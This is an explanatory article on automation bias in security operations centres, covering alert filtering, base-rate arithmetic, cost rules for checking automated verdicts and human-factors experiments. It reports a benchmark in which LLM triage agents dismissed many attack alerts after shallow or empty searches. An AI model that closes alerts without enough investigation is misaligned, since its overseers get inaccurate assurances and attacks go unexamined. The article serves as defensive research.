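# Automation bias in supervising automated security detection, and intrusions that stay below alert thresholds

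## How automated detection passes its findings to people

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, reviews alerts and responds to intrusions. Its analysts cannot read everything those systems record. Sophos, a security company that monitors networks for many customers, takes in more than 800 billion events a day on one of its platforms. Software therefore examines the events first and shows analysts a very small fraction of them.

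This division of labour can fail on either side. The software may never pass on the activity of an intruder whose individual steps all look ordinary. The analysts may give the software's output more weight than its reliability warrants and too little to other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Both failures depend on what the software filters out and how often its verdicts can be right.

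### From log record to closed alert

Suppose an employee's account that has only ever used development servers logs in to an administration server. A thief may have the password, or the employee may have new duties. The server writes a log record, and a detector compares it with the account's history. Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles*, an account of a 2026 conference talk by its data scientist François Labrèche, gives a login like this as an example of what a detector may flag. It also counts what remained after each stage of filtering over two weeks.

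| Stage | What remained | What left the analysts' view |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 11.8 trillion events | Activity that no system recorded |
| Detectors | 2.6 billion alerts | Events that matched no rule or scored too low |
| Grouping | 251.4 million alerts | Separate alerts, now merged into one |
| Suppression | 211 million alerts | Alerts that the context explained away |
| Severity label | 138,917 alerts | Everything rated medium or lower |
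| Prioritisation model | 81,573 alerts | Alerts with a low predicted chance of being a threat |

Some detectors look for an exact match, such as a known malicious address. Others compute a score, such as the probability that an intruder typed a given command, and raise an alert only when the score passes the alert threshold. Only 0.02% of events got through this stage, and an analyst sees the rest only by searching for them.

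If the login does raise an alert, software may group it with other alerts about the same user and machine, and a suppression rule may then remove it. Sophos gives the example of an organisation's own vulnerability scanner, whose probing is authorised but looks hostile. Maintainers can also write such an exception into the detection rule itself. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) stresses that, unlike triage, which deals with alerts one at a time, narrowing a rule is permanent, and later events of that kind raise no alert for anyone to review.

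Filtering by severity label set aside more than 99.9% of the remaining alerts. The detector usually assigns the label from a fixed setting, which Sophos acknowledges is not always precise. If the detector's author rated first-time logins as medium, the alert in this example is set aside at this step. Other SOCs replace the label with risk-based alerting, which *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes. Software collects all alerts in a central index, and expert-written rules give each a risk score, higher for a critical server than for an ordinary machine. An analyst receives a combined alert only if the rules find high-risk activity.

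Alerts that the label sets aside can still matter. In the Sophos data, two critical alerts about possible password theft led analysts to an infection by an infostealer (malware that collects passwords). They confirmed it with lower-severity alerts about the same user and machine. Two of those were malware detections that the model had scored as unlikely threats, probably because such detections are often wrong. The lower-severity alerts were already available, but analysts had no reason to open them until the critical alerts crossed the threshold.

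In triage, an analyst gives an alert its first review and either closes it or escalates it to more senior analysts for a second review. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven SOCs, about how they do this. Much of the work depended on local knowledge that the alert did not contain. One analyst had learnt to check customers' working weeks after traffic suddenly stopped because a customer's staff had Fridays off. For the first-time login, the analyst might need to know that the employee changed jobs on Monday. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review.

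### When software closes the alert

Software now closes some alerts too. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a model that Sophos runs in a live SOC. The model learns from analysts' past decisions to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate a new alert. Its most influential inputs are how often analysts investigated alerts of the same category at the same customer over the past day, week and month. If the probability falls below a cut-off, the system closes the alert before anyone sees it. The operators set the cut-off based on how many misses they can accept.

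Over six months the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. To estimate its errors, the developers sent human analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed, spread evenly across the alert categories. They estimated a false negative rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same incident had set off another alert that the system passed on.

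The results are good, but Sophos staff were evaluating a Sophos system. The definition of an error deserves more attention than this conflict of interest. A false negative here is an alert that analysts would have investigated. If analysts habitually dismiss some kind of malicious activity, the model learns to dismiss it too, and the people who review the sample have the same habit. Turcotte and colleagues trace both fully missed incidents to analysts' wrong labels.

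The industry seems to tolerate a miss rate of under 2%, which Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) give as the usual limit for production filters in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Vendors tend to advertise how well their products handle false alerts instead. *Carbon Filter* (2025) presents a triage tool, already in commercial use, that cuts false alerts by more than 82% for customers who may face tens of millions of alerts a day. Rapid7 (2025), a security vendor, claims a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its AI triage product and says that every alert is documented and open to human intervention. Nobody independent has confirmed that figure, and even if it is right, it doesn't show how many malicious alerts the product also closes.

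The newest tools proposed for triaging alerts are agents built on large language models, which search the logs for evidence before deciding. Tsegai and colleagues gave five common designs the same 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them attack-related. The designs wrongly dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Empty searches caused many of these errors. When an agent's queries returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if finding nothing in one place ruled out an attack. A sixth design, the researchers' own, assigned a separate agent to challenge each proposed verdict and required stronger evidence for dismissal. It wrongly dismissed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. This was a benchmark, and nearly all its attack alerts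 came from early scanning of web servers, so the percentages do not carry over to a working SOC. They do suggest that an agent able to investigate may still close an alert before it has investigated enough.

### Four outcomes and two ways to change them

Each event has one of four outcomes, whatever does the judging. A malicious event that raises an alert is a hit, and one that does not is a miss. A harmless event that raises an alert is a false positive, and one that does not is a correct rejection.

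Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such decisions, separates a detector's ability from its readiness to raise an alarm. Take a detector that scores events from 0 to 100. Harmless events average 40 and malicious ones 70, and both sets of scores spread around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages measured in standard deviations:

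d′ = (70 − 40) / 10 = 3

The criterion is the amount of evidence required to call an event malicious. For a detector, it is the alert threshold. With the threshold at 60, this detector catches 84% of malicious events and flags 2.3% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 50 raises those figures to 98% and 16%, but d′ is still 3, so the detector is no better at telling the two apart. Catching 98% while flagging only 2.3% requires a detector that raises the malicious average to 80, which is a d′ of 4. The criterion and d′ also describe a human analyst, who may miss attacks because they look like ordinary work or because the analyst requires a lot of evidence.

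### Why most alerts are false even when the detector is good

The percentages above don't account for how rare attacks are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) showed how much this matters, using a hypothetical small site with a few tens of workstations. The site writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million are malicious, a base rate of 0.002%.

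Treat each record as one event and give the site an excellent detector, which catches 99% of malicious events and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it catches 19.8 of the 20 malicious events. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,980 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. The analyst receives about 1,020 alerts, and about 2% of them are real. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in general form:

share of alerts that are real = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

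Axelsson preferred to group the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. At the same 0.1% false alarm rate, that gives 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so again about 2% of alarms are real.

This detector raises an alert on 0.1% of harmless events (its false positive rate), and 98% of its alerts are for harmless events (its false alarm share). A vendor who quotes the first figure and an analyst who complains about the second can both be right. The two measures are easy to confuse, partly because writers use "false alarm rate" for both.

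Nearly all the events a detector examines are harmless, so the share of its alarms that are real depends mostly on its false positive rate, and catching more attacks hardly raises it. Axelsson calculated that even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

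When a detector raises no alert about an event, it is almost certainly right, because almost all events are harmless. This is true however bad the detector is, and even one that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.998% of events. An analyst who judges a detector by how rarely the events it ignored turned out to be malicious will therefore learn almost nothing about whether it catches intruders.

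Moving the threshold trades one problem for the other. Assume bell-curve scores again, now with the d′ of about 5.4 that the excellent detector's two rates imply. Three settings of its threshold give these daily results:

| Threshold | Malicious events caught, of 20 | Harmless events flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 17.5 | 10 | 64% |
| As above | 19.8 | 1,000 | 2% |
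| Lower | 19.98 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold catches one more malicious event every five or six days but adds about 9,000 alerts a day. Raising it shortens the queue enough that one person could read it in a morning, but misses two or three more malicious events a day. A SOC with few analysts has an obvious reason to prefer the higher setting, but it then misses the malicious events that look most ordinary.

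Laboratory tests can hide this. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that research data sets typically contain far too many attacks, and cites one that is 40% attacks. On such a set, more than 99% of the excellent detector's alerts would be real.

### What "99% false positives" means

A lead analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues estimated that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and said the team still had to look at them. In the accompanying survey, one respondent said 1 alert in 100 was real, and another said 50 in 200. The sample was small, recruited through the researchers' contacts, and drawn mostly from the security industry in Europe, so it cannot establish a typical figure.

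The practitioners interviewed distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the detector correctly reports something that the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java constantly and correctly fires at companies that run them. Interviewees attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers. Other alarms come from crude rules. One customer sold furniture listed as a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

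*The Exclusion Ratchet* reports figures from Yang and colleagues, who observed between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day in a working SOC. Only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or about two to thirteen alerts a day. Another 27% were attack attempts that led to no compromise, and 49% were correct matches on activity with a business justification. If only true attacks count, 99.99% of the alerts were false, but in about three quarters of all alerts the detector had correctly identified what it was built to find.

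Each SOC sets its own policy on what counts as a true positive. The SOC studied in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) counts an alert as a true positive only if it led to an incident report, and it reports an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. When a rule there correctly detects a failed break-in, the alert usually does not count as a true positive.

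## What counts as automation bias

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" after studying pilots who flew a simulator with imperfect automated aids. Mosier and Linda Skitka, who repeated the work with students, defined it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people take a mental short cut by accepting the tool's output instead of looking at the evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also include cases where people see contradictory evidence and still side with the tool, and they treat these cases as the severe form.

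### Omission and commission errors

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, Skitka describes two kinds of error that can result from automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite other information that contradicts it.

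Suppose an intruder copies customer records out of a network every night and no detector raises an alert. The analyst on duty in the security operations centre makes an omission error if a chart of outgoing traffic clearly shows the transfers but the analyst does not investigate them because there was no alert. If no system had recorded the transfers, the analyst would have had no evidence to weigh against the absence of an alert, and the miss would not be automation bias.

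Suppose a detector labels an administrator's scheduled backup as data theft. The analyst makes a commission error by disabling the administrator's account even though the maintenance calendar lists the backup for that hour.

If a triage tool wrongly labels an alert as benign and an analyst closes it for that reason, despite contrary evidence in the logs, the analyst makes a commission error. The analyst has acted on a wrong output, even though the result is a missed attack, as with most omission errors.

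### Other reasons for closing a real alert

Take the first-time login to an administration server again. An analyst closes the alert without opening the logs, and the login turns out to be a thief's. The closed ticket looks the same whichever of these explanations is true:

| Explanation | Why the analyst did not open the logs | What might have prevented the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A triage tool had labelled the alert benign, and the analyst took that as settling it | Showing the alert without the label |
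| Complacency | The tool had been right for months, and the analyst had stopped checking it | Regular checks on a sample of its verdicts |
| Alert fatigue | Hundreds of false alerts had dulled the analyst's attention to all alerts | Fewer false alerts |
| Distrust of alarms | The detector is usually wrong, and the analyst assumed it was wrong again | A detector with a better record |
| Lack of capacity | The analyst wanted to check but had two minutes per alert | More time or more staff |

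Complacency is the hardest of these to separate from automation bias. Complacency concerns how often someone checks a tool, while automation bias concerns how much the tool's output counts in a particular decision. An analyst can be complacent for a year without consequence if the tool makes no mistakes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concludes that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An analyst who rarely checks verdicts will also tend to accept the wrong ones, so a single incident will often fit both descriptions.

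Lack of capacity can cause people who don't trust a tool at all to miss things, and those misses can look like over-trust. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how this could happen in breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-ray images for a specialist to examine. Making the software more sensitive usually adds false marks. The specialist spends time ruling out each one, has less time to search the rest of the image, and may overlook a cancer there. Similarly, a security analyst with a queue of false alerts has less time to look for intrusions that raised no alert.

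### Distrusting alarms and trusting silence

"Trust in the detector" is too coarse a term, because a detector produces both alarms and silence. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning system raises an alarm, from reliance, which is doing nothing when it is silent. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had pointed to this distinction. Students used a warning indicator to help them look for a visual signal, and they kept responding to invalid warnings throughout. According to Alberdi and colleagues, too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

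For any single record, an analyst can have good reason to doubt a detector's alarms but accept its silence. With the excellent detector at Axelsson's hypothetical site, only about 2% of alerts are real, while only about one in five million records that raise no alert is part of an intrusion.

Those odds do not carry over to longer periods. The same detector misses a malicious record about once every five days, or six times a month. Some of those records will belong to intrusions that set off other alerts, but an analyst who treats a month without alerts as proof of a clean network is relying on the detector far more than its miss rate justifies.

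People's reports of their own trust are a poor guide to which of these they are doing. Alberdi and colleagues found signs of automation bias among screening specialists who also reported mistrusting the software. In one of Skitka's experiments, students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, and they still missed many of the events it didn't announce. An analyst who often complains about false alarms may therefore still rely on the detector to catch everything important.

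### When deferring is a mistake

No SOC can check everything, so accepting a tool's verdict unchecked is often the right decision. That depends on how much effort the check would take and how much harm it could prevent.

Suppose a tool gives an alert a benign verdict. If the analyst accepts it unchecked, the expected loss is the probability that the verdict is wrong times the loss that follows if it is. If the analyst checks, the organisation pays for the check and still bears the loss in cases where the verdict is wrong and the check fails to reveal it. Subtracting one from the other leaves a simple rule. Checking pays when

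P(verdict wrong) × P(check finds it) × loss > cost of checking

Loss here means what the organisation could still avoid losing by finding out now. The figures below are invented and assume ten minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour.

| | Cheap miss | Costly miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the alert | Adware on a test machine that staff wipe every week | Unusual login to the server that controls every account |
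| P(verdict wrong) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| P(check finds it) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Avoidable loss | $2,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected saving from a check | $1 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the check | $10 | $10 |
| Better decision | Accept the verdict | Check |

The tool is equally reliable in both columns, and the analyst would be deferring to it in the same way. That is sensible for the test machine, where checking every such alert would waste $9 each time, but negligent for the server. With the server's costs, accepting the verdict unchecked would make sense only if the tool were wrong less than once in 100,000 such verdicts.

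Each term is easy to get wrong. P(verdict wrong) is the share of benign verdicts that are wrong, not the share of attacks that the tool dismisses. A tool that wrongly dismisses 2 of 100 attack alerts and correctly dismisses 9,900 harmless ones has a 2% miss rate, but only about 1 in 5,000 of its benign verdicts is wrong. P(check finds it) depends on whether the check brings in new information. An analyst who reruns the tool's search will probably also find nothing, so the check adds very little, however careful the analyst is.

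Evidence against a particular verdict changes the first term, the chance that the verdict is wrong. Say the analyst notices that the owner of the test machine is on holiday, and that such a discrepancy is 50 times as common when a benign verdict is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the verdict is wrong rise from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 20. The expected saving from a check rises from $1 to about $48, which justifies a ten-minute check even for the cheap miss. An analyst who ignores the discrepancy because the tool is right 99.9% of the time gives the verdict more weight than it warrants, since the tool's average reliability no longer applies to this case.

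When time is short, checking one alert also means giving up what another check could have found. An analyst with an eight-hour shift can do 48 ten-minute checks. If 200 alerts are each worth checking, 152 go unchecked, and missing an attack among them does not show bias. Spending the 48 checks on test machines while the servers wait would be a mistake in setting priorities, but automation bias would explain it only if the tool's labels had determined the order.

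### What a study has to show

A single miss is rarely enough to tell whether someone was biased, but researchers can test for automation bias by comparing people with and without the automated aid on the same cases. If the bias is present, people with the aid should miss more of the cases that the aid gets wrong.

Agreement with wrong advice counts as automation bias only if the advice caused it. Some attacks resemble ordinary work so closely that they fool both people and software. For example, a triage tool might label 100 attack alerts as benign, and analysts who see the labels might dismiss 40 of them. If analysts who see the same alerts without labels dismiss 38, the labels account for only two of the misses, but if they dismiss 5, the labels account for 35.

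Skitka ran this comparison with 80 students who watched gauges and a map while tracking a moving target with a joystick. Half had an automated aid that announced events, and the researchers told them that the aid could fail but the instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events on the same instruments, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. The aid was still useful overall, even though it caused automation bias, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

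The same experiment's evidence on commission errors is weaker because it had no unaided group for comparison. Students followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong directives. Skitka reasoned that people cannot commit such an error without an aid to follow. This is true by definition, but researchers can still count how often unaided people take the same wrong action. A security study could give aided and unaided groups the records of the scheduled backup and count how many people in each disable the administrator's account.

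Even a clear gap between the groups does not establish its cause. If the aid also produced false alerts that used up its group's time, overload might explain the extra misses, as in the screening example. The groups therefore need equal time and equal access to the evidence, and researchers should ideally record what each person opened. Averages can also hide differences between people and cases. In the screening study, Alberdi and colleagues found that the software reduced errors by some specialists on some cases and increased errors by others, whereas earlier studies had reported that on average it helped or made no difference.

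Omission errors are also hard to measure in SOCs. Nobody can watch billions of events a day unaided, so a control group without a detector would miss nearly everything. A fair comparison has to use a set of records small enough for a person to search, but unaided analysts then perform better than they would at work.

### Three borderline cases

*An analyst may not reopen alerts that the software has closed.* One of those alerts was real, and the analyst had doubts about its closure. The analyst made no decision, so the analyst showed no automation bias. Whoever wrote the policy did make a decision, and the cost rule applies to it. Sophos, whose triage model also closes alerts before anyone sees them, had analysts check a sample, so it based its delegation on evidence, whether or not that evidence was good enough. A manager who imposed the same policy because the product had a good reputation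 could much more reasonably be accused of bias.

An analyst who closes a real alert because the detector is usually wrong has made a possibly serious miss, but it counts as distrust of alarms rather than automation bias, because the analyst gave the automated output too little weight. Kahn and colleagues likewise discuss a case in which a bias against automation did the harm. The detector's bad record doesn't by itself excuse the decision. If 2% of its alerts are real, and a $10 check finds half of the real ones, checking is worth the cost whenever the avoidable loss is above $1,000. The analyst may fairly reply that there isn't enough capacity to check a thousand such alerts every day, which would take 170 hours, but that is a separate justification from the detector's record.

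*An analyst reads contrary evidence and still defers.* Whether this is automation bias depends on how strong the evidence was. After the holiday discrepancy, the benign verdict was still about 95% likely to be right. An analyst who continued to believe it would be reasoning correctly, and would be at fault only for closing the alert without the check. But if the account's owner had phoned to say that the login was not theirs, accepting the benign verdict would mean trusting the tool far more than is justified.

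Skitka's studies suggest that this last kind of deference may be less common than failing to look. She asked whether automation bias "is in fact, a bias", and gave students written emergencies in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. In one, 70 students chose which of two aircraft engines to shut down, knowing how reliable each source was. They showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, students again showed no general preference for the computer, but they tended to favour whichever source recommended doing something. So some people who obeyed wrong directives in the earlier experiments may have been favouring action rather than automation. That would not explain why an analyst accepts a benign verdict, which recommends doing nothing. The students also made hypothetical choices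 with both readings and exact reliability figures in front of them, whereas an analyst usually has to find the contrary evidence and seldom knows how often the tool is wrong.

### Does the word "bias" blame the analyst?

Some researchers object to this vocabulary. Alberdi and colleagues report Neville Moray's argument that talk of complacency blames operators when the problem often lies in the tool. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon made the related point that operators may know an aid is unreliable and still depend on it to save their attention for other work. The choice of words has practical consequences because an organisation that diagnoses complacency will tend to order training, which does not give operators more time or make contrary evidence easier to find.

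The objection is right about many individual cases, but the concept is still valid. In an experiment with an unaided control group, "bias" means a measured difference in misses. The two groups have similar people and see the same events, but only one has the aid, so the result shows that introducing the aid caused the extra misses. If anything, this suggests that the design is at fault, and it does not show whether the people who used the aid were lazy.

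Kahn and colleagues look for causes of automation bias in the user, the technical design and the organisation. After crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, American road-safety investigators found that drivers had misused it and that its design did not do enough to keep them engaged. In the British Post Office scandal, the organisation prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on faulty accounting software, despite substantial evidence that the software was wrong. Kahn and colleagues call this automation bias and quote a researcher who blames management.

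The cost rule helps to assign responsibility correctly because it applies to whoever had the power to order a check. Suppose a manager allows two minutes per alert, and a ten-minute check of the unusual server login would save $1,000 on average. An analyst who accepts the tool's verdict to stay within the limit may well miss an intruder, but the manager's decision to set that limit is what fails the rule.

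## How people come to over-trust reliable automation

Time pressure is only one reason people leave a tool's output unchecked. In laboratory experiments, participants who knew the automated aid could fail and could see contrary evidence on their screens still failed to catch many of its mistakes. Most of these experiments simulate cockpits or control rooms, where an operator supervises equipment that usually works.

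### Steady reliability and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine was meant to detect system malfunctions. The routine caught only some, and the researchers measured how well participants noticed the ones it missed.

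For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than the other group. Some of them had a routine that was consistently poor, so the result is about the effect of consistency and does not by itself prove that people check a more reliable aid less.

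The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The failures were easy enough to see, but noticing them took attention that steering and fuel management also required. A security operations centre that tests a triage tool by having analysts review its verdicts in a quiet room may therefore overestimate how many errors the same analysts will catch on a busy shift.

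People who watch for rare events over a long period detect fewer of them as time passes. Although the delay of 20 minutes suggests this vigilance decrement, it cannot explain the 1993 result, because participants with the variable routine had been watching for just as long. Researchers have observed the decrement in train operation, industrial process control and the monitoring of networks for intrusions. It doesn't depend on trusting a machine, since a person watching a plain radar screen for hours can show it too. This difference matters in a SOC because a break may restore a tired analyst's attention, but an analyst who has learnt that a tool rarely needs checking will probably come back with the same habit.

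### What happens when the aid fails for the first time

In another experiment, reported in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. An automated aid gave correct advice for several trials and then failed once, giving one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

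While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced the workload. When it failed, wrong advice harmed accuracy much more than missing advice did. Participants who lost the advice took longer and lost some accuracy, but they could still work on the fault themselves.

In a SOC, the closest match to missing advice is an alert without the triage tool's usual verdict. The analyst can see that the verdict is missing and knows a decision is due. An intrusion that raises no alert gives no such cue, so the milder effect of missing advice is no reason to worry less about intrusions the detector misses. When the aid in Skitka's experiment failed to announce events, students using it missed far more of those events than students without an aid did.

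Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured how often people follow an aid's first wrong diagnosis. They trained 56 engineering students to run a space capsule's simulated life-support system. An alarm signaled each fault, and the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

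Fourteen participants worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one that diagnosed the cause of each fault. The researchers told those 42 the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed the next. Eighteen of the 42, or 43%, ordered the wrong repair. Only one of the 14 unaided participants got the same fault wrong.

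The aid was still useful on average. Over the 18 earlier faults, aided participants were right nearly every time, while unaided participants were right about 91% of the time. With the fault that the aid got wrong included, the figures are roughly 98% and 91%. An organisation that counts correct decisions would therefore keep the aid, but one that could lose everything through a single wrong decision would need to know which decisions the aid gets wrong.

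The share of participants who follow a wrong diagnosis can differ widely from this 43%. Manzey and colleagues report that it was 21% and 75% in two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues, which used much the same task.

Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights with staged automation failures and observed both omission and commission errors. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), whose work Manzey and colleagues summarise, provide a clearer comparison because their pilots also flew without an aid. The pilots had to handle ice on either the wings or the tail, and each calls for a different response. They made more correct decisions than they did unaided when the aid's advice was right, and fewer when it was wrong. Their mistakes came mostly from following the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted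 it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only described the icing.

### Opening the evidence without taking it in

Of the 18 participants who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in the space capsule simulation, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues could tell because the simulation hid each reading until the participant clicked on it. Failure to check can therefore explain only the wrong repairs by the other seven, who had not opened all the readings they needed.

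Participants who caught the mistake spent longer on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The researchers compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They doubt that the participants who missed the mistake weighed the contradiction and sided with the aid, since the training had been thorough and the readings were unambiguous.

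Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that viewing times alone cannot show what someone was thinking, so they ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown. They concluded that people can follow wrong advice because they check too little, knowingly discount the contrary evidence, or look at that evidence without taking it in.

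This makes it harder to audit analysts. A SOC can easily record whether an analyst opened the relevant logs before closing an alert, but that does not prove the analyst checked the alert properly, even though a manager might treat it as proof. The 11 participants who looked at everything and still ordered the wrong repair would have passed an audit of this kind.

### How less checking leads to still less

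Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains over-trust by the competition for attention between manual and automated tasks. Operators can see manual tasks suffer as soon as they neglect them, while the automated task seems to run without supervision. If the automation has worked well so far, operators shift their attention to the manual tasks and check the automation less.

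When an operator skips a check, usually nothing bad happens, because the automation is usually right. The saved effort is an immediate reward. An operator who checks less also finds fewer of the errors that do occur and, with fewer errors as a warning, checks even less. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a self-amplifying process.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, uses a simple formula for where operators look:

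chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly a display catches the eye, and effort is the work of moving attention to it. Expectancy is how likely the operator thinks something is to happen there, and value is how much the task behind the display matters. The four terms are scored on a common scale, so the formula ranks displays by how often people will look at them. Reliable automation lowers expectancy. Of the four terms, only value gives an analyst a reason to open the raw log behind a benign verdict, since nothing in the log flashes, opening it takes a search, and it has rarely contained a surprise.

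The space-capsule data partly support this account. Over three 40-minute blocks in which the aid was always right, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary for checking it. Their checking of the necessary readings did not decline. Dropping superfluous checks is good practice, so this decline was not yet harmful. Participants also skipped more of the necessary steps when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of these steps when a check took two readings, but 91.1% when it also required them to intervene in the system.

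### Counting undiscovered errors as successes

A calculation shows how a careful person could enter the same loop. Suppose an analyst starts with no idea how often a triage tool is wrong and treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The analyst then sees n verdicts that all appear to be right. By Bayes' theorem, the expected error rate is

1 / (n + 2)

This gives about 8% after ten verdicts and about 0.1% after 1,000. If k of the n verdicts turned out to be wrong, the estimate becomes (k + 1) / (n + 2).

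The formula is sound only if the analyst would have noticed every error. An analyst who accepts a wrong benign verdict usually gets no sign that it was wrong, so the error goes into the count as one more success. Say that the tool is actually wrong in 1% of its benign verdicts, or 10 in 1,000, and that a check exposes a wrong verdict half the time. The analyst's estimate then depends on how many verdicts the analyst checks:

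| Share of verdicts checked | Errors found, of 10 (average) | Chance of finding none | Estimated error rate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0.1% | 0.60% |
| 20% | 1 | 35% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 78% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 95% | 0.10% |

The true error rate is 1% in every row. An analyst who checks one verdict in twenty will probably find nothing wrong and will estimate the error rate at about a tenth of its true value.

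That estimate then affects whether the analyst checks the next verdict. If a $10 check finds half of the wrong verdicts, an analyst who knows that 1% of verdicts are wrong will find checking worthwhile whenever the avoidable loss is above $2,000. An analyst who believes the figure is 0.1% will check only when the avoidable loss is above $20,000. This second analyst applies the cost rule correctly but uses an error rate that is too low, and so checks less often and moves further down the table.

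The calculation should count only the verdicts that someone has checked. The analyst who checked 50 of the 1,000 and found no errors should use n = 50, which gives about 2%, or nearly 4% after allowing for errors that the checks would miss. The other 950 verdicts are not evidence of accuracy, no matter how long the system has appeared to succeed.

People do not follow this formula closely. Skitka's students overestimated how often their aid failed to announce events, yet they still missed many of the unannounced events. A mistaken belief about the error rate therefore cannot fully explain these misses, and habit or competing demands on attention must account for some of them.

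People's beliefs about an aid probably play some part in over-trust. In Skitka's data, students who thought the aid gave wrong directives more often made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. (The text of her report describes the opposite relationship, apparently contradicting its own table.) Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, and these correlations were stronger (0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission errors). These figures come from only 39 students, who answered after the session, so some may have been describing how they had already behaved. Slides published by the National Academies also warn against using stated trust to measure dependence on automation, because the two are often weakly correlated.

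Discovering a failure can reverse the process. In the second space-capsule experiment, some participants saw five correct diagnoses before the decisive wrong one, and others saw 20. Half of each group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. Manzey and colleagues found that failures had a stronger effect than a run of correct diagnoses. In the earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without a proper check.

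A failure can only have this effect if the person notices it. An analyst who opens the contrary evidence but doesn't take it in may believe that the check confirmed the verdict. Such a check distorts the analyst's estimate more than no check would, because it makes an error look like a verified success.

### Better on routine work and worse in a failure

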